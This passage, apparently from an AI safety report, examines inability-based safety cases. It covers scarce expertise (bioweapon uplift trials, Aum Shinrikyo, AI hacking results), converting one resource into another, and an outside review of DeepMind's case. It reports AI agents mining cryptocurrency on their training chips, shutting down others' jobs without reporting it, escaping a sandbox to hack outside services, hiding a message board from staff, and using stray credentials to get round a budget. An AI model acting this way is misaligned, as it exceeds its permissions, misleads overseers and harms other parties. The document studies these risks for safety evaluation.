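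In an April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for its previous models. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. In August, the company raised the rating to "low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company's argument still implied a very low risk from the pathways it covered, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both accounts can be true, since an incident can reduce a company's confidence in its reasoning without revealing a new pathway. The list of pathways in August was essentially the same as in February. The change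 in rating therefore reflects growing doubt about the whole assessment, and is weak evidence about whether models had become better at acquiring resources.

Part of the doubt concerned Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release it but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios. The company was less confident about this model than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in ability. A model that no customer can use may thus be in a more sensitive position than any released model. Anthropic's reports cover its internal models too, but a developer that tested for acquisition only before a public release would never test such a model.

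thezvi also thinks that Anthropic relies too heavily on its list of eight pathways. If the company designed its precautions with those eight in mind, its success against them says little about how it would cope with an unexpected one.

Another of thezvi's objections is that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas recent incidents at OpenAI mostly involved harm that was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. This matters for privileged positions because an organization that has granted a model access can no longer argue that the model is unable to misuse it. The organization must then rely heavily on evidence about the model's goals, which offers little protection against mistakes. The hospital's ordering agent, for example, could leave a ward without supplies because it misread a delivery date.

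## Harms limited by scarce expertise

Most of the dishonest bank employees needed little technical skill because their employers had already given them the necessary access. Some harms are instead skill-gated, because almost anyone could buy the equipment but few people know how to use it.

Biological weapons are the usual example of a harm limited by scarce expertise. Governments can lock up fissile material, but microbes reproduce, and much of the equipment for working with them is standard in laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts skill among the main barriers that keep novices from making such weapons.

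### Written, tacit and organizational knowledge

Written knowledge is whatever people can put into words, formulas or diagrams, such as a laboratory protocol. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down, such as a baker's feel for when the dough is ready. Organizational skill is the ability to coordinate many experts so that they can use each other's results and catch mistakes.

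A model can supply written knowledge in seconds, but Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that this matters less than many threat assessments assume. One example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had to produce an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The staff had extensive protocols and samples, yet production took five years in all. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments.

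Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge is more than a set of tricks that nobody has bothered to write down. Some of it is personal, and a scientist may not realize that a particular habit is the reason an experiment works. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the members separate. Some is built into how an organization divides its work and passes on what it learns. No one person has all of it, so a group that recruits one brilliant scientist may still fail.

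Even extensive written knowledge may do little for a group that lacks practical skill or good management. For instance, if its scientists hide their mistakes from each other, they may never find out why nothing works.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It released large amounts of its biological material in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well, including one who fell into a tank of the material and nearly drowned.

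Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation for the cult's failure is that it never obtained a dangerous strain. The cult clearly had enough money, but its members avoided legitimate suppliers because they feared that someone could trace an order to them. They then began mass production without evidence that they had the right material.

Historians also blame the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program on a lack of tacit knowledge. The program's head had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). At the report's launch, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

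The cult was also badly organized for research. To keep the work secret, the leaders did most of the key tasks themselves, which cut them off from people with useful skills. The hierarchy gave money and authority to some people who were poorly placed to judge the results. These are among the team's conclusions, which Wittes (2011) reprinted in full in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgment. Even slight police pressure made the cult shelve its programs several times.

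Bleek calls the failure "over determined". Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had managed that, it would probably have failed to spread it. Lack of access and lack of skill therefore both limited the cult, but they are hard to separate, because better microbiologists might have noticed that the material was harmless.

The cult's chemical program had the same founder and drew on the same wealth as its biological program, but it produced sarin that killed 20 people in two attacks. Danzig explained the difference by arguing that properly trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, while biological weapons require more hands-on skill. But the materials for the chemical program were also easier to buy, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

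A more skillful group might be able to carry out a biological attack for much less than the millions that Aum spent, and the right advice might have saved Aum from some of its errors. Bleek warns against generalizing from one very strange case, and Danzig's team points out that the cult had serious failures before its successes with chemical weapons.

### Trials with novices

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would have rescued Aum's program. Researchers instead give people harmless tasks that need similar skills and measure uplift, which is how much better they do with a model than without one.

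In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked 10 employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure on bacteria. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. In groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had finished, compared with either two or three of the five without it, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for that group.

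The researchers had a biologist help anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. They also found that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, when the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

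The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and a target result, but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

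The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. One of these was growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

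Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. So the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The number of novices who succeeded also matters to an inability argument. Nine of the 153 novices, about one in 17, completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. A developer could not call that success rate a firm limit if many people were likely to try. The real process would be harder, though. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry a single project from beginning to end.

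AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with some participants working for up to 13 hours on a single task. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

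Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. Every participant had received the scientific paper the task was based on, and the researchers suspect that this meant no one needed a model to find the relevant knowledge.

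*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews these and other studies and concludes that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. It warns against comparing effect sizes directly, since a written test and two months in a laboratory measure different things.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These results have not settled whether tacit knowledge is still a barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even good advice from a model is just more written knowledge. A novice cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and even correct instructions don't give the novice manual skill or account for local differences in equipment and water. She also objects that most assessments stop at making a biological agent. Turning the agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each requiring different skills, and a group must make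 the results of each stage fit the next.

The Active Site trial gives her some support. Models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices who used them requested the right materials no more often than novices who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

Working scientists also doubt that models can replace practical experience. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do physical work in laboratories or outdoors. The scientists felt that AI could not match an expert's tacit knowledge and judgment, such as that of a roboticist who had to improvise repairs at a remote volcano. But many of them rarely used AI for such work, so their opinions are weaker evidence than a trial.

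Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. They reported that models could accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus in the laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats this as the most direct challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument, but adds that neither their work nor related work on laboratory automation demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. Even if a model's guidance is accurate, a novice may not be able to follow it.

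Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet in the Active Site trial, 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded without one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task hard. People can apparently learn at least some of this skill from videos and repeated attempts, and a determined group could practice for much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

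Machines can also take over some of the handwork. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks for AI agents, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues describe another system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do. A robot built with the necessary precision doesn't need a feel for the work. But someone has to own the robot, load it and fix it, so automation may make access the limit instead of skill.

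Much of the disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. Ouagrham-Gormley draws her evidence mainly from programs meant to produce reliable weapons in large quantities, where organizational skill matters a great deal. The trials cover a few early laboratory steps. A novice could master those steps and still be far from a weapon, so neither body of evidence refutes the other.

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with training knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a model might help a specialist cause harm long before it helps a beginner do so. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, and that experts could use AI to work in a neighboring field. Aum's lead biologist was an expert working in a neighboring field, a virologist trying to grow bacteria.

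The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million people, including 50,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million would attempt a mass killing. The country would have about 100 dangerous novices and an average of 0.05 dangerous biologists. A biologist's attempt would have to be 2,000 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This is possible, because a novice's chance of success may be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to try, which may be wrong. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army biodefense laboratory.

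A safety case should cover both novices and experts, but there is much less evidence about experts. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors of the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that a trial with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to create something new. This leaves a gap in the evidence for Anthropic's claim that its model cannot replace the rare talent needed for a novel biological weapon, since a trial with novices could not test it.

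### Expertise in cyberattacks

The model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so a lack of tacit knowledge about physical work is rarely an obstacle. It is less clear whether a lack of technical skill is the main thing that holds attackers back.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. In that scenario, a group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million uses ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized companies.

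The researchers also had language models role-play experts and estimate the same quantities. These simulated experts disagreed about what limits the number of attackers. Some argued that the limit is technical expertise, so AI would enable attacks by groups that have money and organization but few skills. Others argued that the limits are organization and resources, including the $1 million, contacts in criminal networks and the ability to run a long campaign without getting caught. Their estimates were further apart when they had to imagine a more capable AI.

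Arguments between simulated experts are poor evidence about real criminals, but some of the human experts made a similar point. They thought the hardest part of entering the business was getting a ransomware gang to accept you as a partner, and noted that one gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, published ransomware and work alone. The counterargument was that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a gang whose name they know.

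If the skeptics are right, this kind of extortion is limited partly by money and partly by reputation, which is a form of privileged position. But a developer couldn't apply that conclusion to every cyberattack, because an attacker who only wants to destroy a company's data doesn't need a partner, a reputation or a way to collect a ransom.

Technical skill has become much less scarce. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

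The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

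Thesis9 also lists several reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards is the right way to test an inability claim, which must hold without the developer's restrictions. The missing security team is a more serious limitation, because many real companies have one and it might have stopped the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously and responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

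These abilities are also improving faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that two newer models then beat the faster trend. Doubling every eight months gives 2.8-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months gives almost sixfold growth, so a safety case that relied on the slower estimate would have had far too small a margin within a year.

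### Lent and possessed expertise

When someone misuses a model, the model provides expertise to a person who can already do physical work and may have a laboratory. A misaligned model acting on its own has the expertise but may have no way to do the physical work.

A novice using a model does not gain all of its expertise. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. Many of the novices did not know how to get the best out of the models or when to trust them. A trial with novices can therefore make a model look much less skillful than it is, and a test of the model alone can exaggerate how much a novice would gain from it.

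When the work is digital, a misaligned model isn't limited by the skill of the people it works through. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no skilled user or physical help against a computer network. In a laboratory, a model would have to work through robots or people. Unskilled people would be in much the same position as the Active Site novices, and their lack of practice might hold the model back too. But the novices had to work out what to ask, whereas a model in charge could plan the whole project and check each step. A trial to measure this would let the model direct the work.

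A limit on what a model can acquire does not reduce the skill it already gained in training. That skill is also cheap to use. A system with $100,000 could pay for 2,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest at $50 each, not counting any compute its users supply.

Copying a model can also make expertise less scarce. A human expert takes years to train and can work on only one thing at a time, but every copy of a model has the same skills as the original. But the copies share the same gaps, so a thousand of them would not necessarily have the varied experience of a good research team.

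A developer who claims that a lack of skill prevents a harm has to test that skill directly. For misuse, testers have to study people with different levels of training as they use the model. For misalignment, they have to give the model good tools and see how far it can get alone or by directing others. In both cases, they have to bring out the model's best performance.

Such tests are slow compared with the pace of new releases. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. Righetti recommends running large trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmarks in between. But models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so a benchmark can rarely show that a new model lacks the skill. A developer who cited the 2025 trial in a safety case for a late-2026 model would have to explain why more than a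 year of progress had not changed the result.

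## When one input can be used to obtain another

Conversion means using one input to obtain another, as when a rich burglar bribes a guard for the alarm code. The test for a limiting input excludes this possibility, but a real burglar might try it. Conversion makes the sorting of harms unstable, because a harm limited by access becomes one limited by money as soon as someone offers to sell the access.

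### Buying a position

Some criminals break into company networks and sell the access to others. Rapid7, a security company, examined a sample of these offers from three criminal forums in the second half of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Rapid7 found that the average price was just over $2,700 and that nearly 40% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000. In 71.4% of sales, the buyer also got some level of privilege on the network.

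When Rapid7 later examined five forums, the average asking price was $113,275, about 40 times the earlier average. The two newly added forums supplied 429 of the 530 offers and may attract sellers with bigger targets, so the higher average does not show that comparable access had become 40 times as expensive.

A system with $100,000 could buy access to 37 networks at the earlier average price and to none at the later one. When setting c, the lowest cost of any route, a developer should use the price of the cheapest access that would serve the route rather than either average. A few very expensive offers can raise the average while cheap ones remain on sale.

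Criminals also pay employees directly. In 2025, an IT worker at C&M Software, a Brazilian company connected to the country's instant payment system, told police he had sold his login for about $2,700. The thieves took more than $100 million, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. One institution reported losing $97 million, according to LACNIC's *Multi million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025).

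That comes to about $37,000 stolen for every dollar of the bribe. In the earlier example of a proportional harm, a developer with a $100,000 ceiling had to show that each dollar spent would cause less than $10,000 of damage. The thieves presumably had other expenses, and the theft was well short of $1 billion, but a small payment to the right person can do far more damage than the same money spent on fraudulent phone calls.

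The Brazilian price was not unusually high. The security firm Check Point found criminals offering employees up to $15,000 for internal access, according to Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security*. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* reports that the most sought-after insiders can approve transactions or restore accounts, so their access may cost more than an ordinary login. Apart from the Brazilian case, this evidence comes from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about such threats. An advertised price also does not prove that anyone paid it.

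Someone with money can also hire experts, as companies do every day. A few scientists already offer specialized skills on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people.

### What positions, skill and persuasion can yield

A position can yield money, as the dishonest bank employees showed. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by an association of fraud examiners, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss more than nine times that of frauds by ordinary employees. Across all cases, the median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, so a small number of very large frauds must account for much of the total. A developer estimating how much money a position could yield should look at those large cases rather than the typical one.

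A position can also yield compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an AI agent that, unprompted, diverted some of the chips used in its own training to mine cryptocurrency. The developers first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attacker, then found that the suspicious network traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code. An agent in this position could in principle use its access to get compute, then use the compute to get money through mining.

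In a test from *ClashBench* (2026), an agent lacked the chip memory it needed for its task, so it shut down two other users' training jobs, which it did not mention in its final report. The agent's permissions on the shared machine let it take the compute without buying any.

Skill can be used to obtain access. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

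Persuasion can be used to obtain any of the other inputs, since people control all of them. North Korean IT workers have persuaded foreign companies to hire them under other identities, which gives them both a salary and an insider's position. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026), a post by a company that investigates such fraud, reports that some of these workers are among their employers' top performers.

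There is less evidence that AI systems can do the same. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from both companies tried to trick a person into running malicious code. This is much weaker evidence than an agent winning a job would be. But developers may also be testing for the wrong capabilities. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues listed the ability to persuade powerful individuals to take extreme actions among the capabilities that tests focused on misuse typically left out.

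### The set of inputs within reach

To allow for conversion, an analyst can start with everything the system holds, including whatever others supply, and call this set H₀. Each possible conversion has a list of inputs it needs and an input it yields. The analyst adds everything the system could obtain from what it has, then repeats the step with the larger set:

Hₙ₊₁ = Hₙ ∪ {every input that some conversion yields from inputs in Hₙ}

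The process stops when a round adds nothing new. The final set, H*, contains everything within the system's reach, and a harm is out of reach only if no route to it lies entirely within H*.

In the earlier two-route example, route A needed $10 million and 20 people, while route B needed an administrator account and two days of expert work. Suppose a model has the expert skill but no account, and its developer has measured its earnings and set a ceiling of $1 million. If someone will sell the account for $50,000, the model can buy it and use route B, with $950,000 left over.

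The next round may open route A as well. Suppose the account controls a payment system from which the model could divert $12 million. The model would then have $12.95 million, enough to hire 20 people at $100,000 each and still have the $10 million that route A requires. The $1 million was only what the model could earn before it had the account. A developer who wants a ceiling on money has to calculate it from H*, including what the model could steal from any position it could reach.

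Lowering the ceiling on money helps only when the model has to buy its access. If the model could obtain no more than $40,000 by any means, it could not buy the account, and both routes would be closed as long as it had no other way to get one. But if a customer had already given the model an administrator account, route B would be open even if the model could obtain no money.

A spending ceiling may have little effect on access that the model can gain through skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on a simulated network used about $50 of compute, though a defended network might cost far more to enter. The developer has to compare the ceiling with the cost of the cheapest way to get an account, which may not be buying it at the market price.

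The calculation can overstate or understate how dangerous a system is. H* counts an input as available if the system could obtain it, even though money can be spent only once. If two inputs cost $600,000 each, a system with $1 million could buy either but not both, yet both would appear in H*. This makes the system look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake in an inability argument. Leaving a possible conversion off the list makes the system look less dangerous than it is, and may hide a route to harm.

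Conversions can also be circular. Money can buy a position that yields more money, which can then buy a better position. Balesni and colleagues suggest that evaluators map dangerous capabilities as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of dependencies in which no chain leads back to its start. That works for capabilities that build on one another, but a diagram of conversions would have to allow loops.

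Computer scientists have long studied a narrower version of this problem, which is whether a user could ever obtain a particular permission, given the rules by which users pass permissions to one another. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman set out the classic model. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) recounts that, depending on how the question is stated, it can be NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, or even undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The difficulty arises when the rules are unrestricted and the system can have infinitely many states, according to *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017).

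The question is much easier to answer under tighter rules. In the take-grant model, where permissions spread only in a few fixed ways, a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the system. *Algorithm for searching bridges of specified types in the protection graph* (2012) gives one step of such a method.

For an inability argument, this means that H* is easy to compute from a short, fixed list of inputs and conversions. No such list exists in the real world, because an AI system could open new accounts, found companies or make copies of itself, and each of these might make further conversions possible. Despite undecidability, a developer may still be able to settle a particular case by assuming that the system could obtain anything that is in doubt. If every route to the harm still requires something outside the resulting set,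 the conclusion is sound. But if too many inputs are in doubt, the developer can rule out very little.

### Affordances that nobody meant to give

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes a system's contextual capabilities from its reachable ones. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually make available to itself. For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it could browse the web, it could find a calculator. Balesni and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that a highly autonomous system could gain affordances its deployer never intended.

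An argument from missing affordances usually describes H₀, but the developer needs to know about H*. The two can differ greatly even when H₀ looks modest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) points out that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Granting that one affordance may therefore grant many others.

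*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this. The researchers gave AI agents a budget of $500 for services such as training and testing, and asked them to improve a weaker model. Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its workspace and used them to send requests to other models. It checked its balance before and after, and confirmed that it had not been charged. It had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, when a monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run. The sum was trivial, but the budget no longer limited what the agent could use.

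In another run, an agent tried to route a test through its own server, and the network rules blocked it. Monitoring and network rules both worked here, but the researchers had imposed these restrictions. A developer could therefore cite them in a control argument but not in an inability argument.

According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had been working together for months before the Hugging Face attack, leaving notes for each other on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know existed. A list of the affordances that OpenAI had deliberately given its agents would not have included the board.

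Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. This would cover a company's plan to give its agent a bank account, but not an agent's discovery of a stray credential, because nobody proposes that change. Their separate security audits might find the credential before the agent does.

These cases don't show that an autonomous system can obtain whatever it needs. The agents started inside their developers' own systems, with compute, tools and network connections already available. Outside those systems, the models that tried to run 15 real businesses all lost money. So Balesni and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to systems that already have such advantages and may be only a few steps from a much better position.

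### What resists exchange

Trust can take years to build, and money does not always speed this up. The evidence is indirect. Some experts in the ransomware study saw acceptance by a gang as the main hurdle for newcomers, but one gang demanded a deposit, which suggests that money can partly substitute for trust. The Brazilian thieves paid for the login of an employee who was already trusted, so they did not have to earn anyone's trust themselves.

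An AI system may also benefit from trust its developer has built. A company that is happy with one model may give the next version the same permissions on the day of its release, so the new model does not need a track record of its own.

An AI also cannot simply buy legal status. AI systems lack legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in a proposal for how courts should weigh evidence about an AI system's actions. So a system cannot hold a license or sign an employment contract in its own name. But a law that requires a human name on a form does not stop a system that can find a person willing to sign, and the North Korean workers show that employers do not always discover that a worker is using someone else's name.

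Tacit knowledge held by a team is harder to buy, because the buyer cannot get it from one member. The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk had state funding and still needed the weapon's designers on site. Aum Shinrikyo had millions and also failed to produce a working biological weapon, though it is a less clear example because the cult apparently failed to obtain a dangerous strain. An individual's practical skill is easier to acquire. Some of Active Site's novices, for example, learned to grow cells with only the internet.

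Even in purely digital research, more money does not reliably produce better results. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget to $1,000 for two agents on two tasks each. Three of the four scores rose, two of them only slightly, and the fourth fell even though the agent spent nearly twice as much. None of the agents used its whole budget. The evidence is weak because each combination had a single run, but it fits the idea that an agent also needs skill to spend money well.

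Time is the hardest input to buy. More workers or copies of a model can divide up some tasks, but at Stepnogorsk, adapting the process to local conditions took three years of experiments, each depending partly on the results of earlier ones. Money can sometimes buy what others spent years building, such as an established company, but only if a suitable one is for sale.

To account for time when calculating H*, a developer can give each conversion a duration and count only the chains that fit within the deployment window. If a system would need four years to earn a promotion to a sensitive post, that conversion does not count in a one-year window. Many digital conversions are much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took just over five hours.

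## What a limit on acquisition can and cannot bound

An acquisition-based claim is one step in a longer argument that a system could not cause a particular harm:

1. Every route to the harm needs at least an amount c of some resource.
2. The system starts with less than c.
3. It cannot acquire the rest during the deployment window.
4. Nothing else can replace the resource or obtain it.
5. Nobody supplies it.

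Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

The logic is sound. If the system starts with x₀, can acquire at most a, and receives s from other people or systems, the harm is out of reach as long as

x₀ + a + s < c

If nobody supplies anything, s is zero. If the resource has a substitute, c is lower than it looked, and if something can be traded for the resource, a is higher.

Any doubt is therefore about the premises. If the doubts are independent, a developer who is 95% sure of each of the five premises should be only 77% sure that all five are true. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the example threshold Clymer and colleagues give, the developer would then have to show that a false premise leads to catastrophe less than about 0.4% of the time.

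### Every route needs a minimum amount of the resource

This premise fails if the developer's list of routes leaves out one that needs few resources. Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that such a list is complete.

The developer does not need a list if the requirement follows from the harm itself. For instance, nobody can heat the planet with 300 megatons of a greenhouse gas unless someone produces 300 megatons of it. This sets a minimum on what the plan uses, but the system might pay for less than that by taking over somebody else's factories, so the developer would also have to show that it could not do so.

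Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on a similar premise. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that the model did not have both. Stealth and awareness have the same role in this argument as money in an acquisition-based claim, since every route to harm supposedly requires them.

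A team of six led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months on an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They concluded that DeepMind had not established the need for such stealth, and gave two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a channel for making important changes and the ordinary checks failed, without any skilled deception.

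Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike accident fully counts. DeepMind could also reply that its argument was about models that scheme. An accident shows that a harmful change can get past the checks, but not how often a deliberate one would, and companies send out many updates that do no such damage. Still, one clear case is enough to cast doubt on a claim about every route. It is an even bigger problem for a premise about money, because anyone who already had permission to send out CrowdStrike's updates could have done the same damage while spending almost nothing.

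The reviewers also looked for DeepMind's evidence that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described this evidence as threat modeling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy. It holds only if oversight of employees has worked, companies watch AI agents at least as closely, and agents resemble employees in the ways that matter. DeepMind itself listed reasons for doubt, such as how fast agents can act.

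The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they thought its gaps were typical of the field. Barrett and colleagues adapted the case in the later study of a fictional robotics firm. They found that many of the objections would have defeated an inability argument on its own but were less serious when the case relied mainly on control measures. They saw strong reasons to remove the inability part. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both studies, so the second is not independent support for the first.

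### The system starts with less than it needs

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer service and lets each copy pay refunds of up to $50 a day. With 10,000 copies, the agent has $500,000 a day to spend. If the developer's ceiling is $100,000, the copies together exceed it fivefold before any has earned anything.

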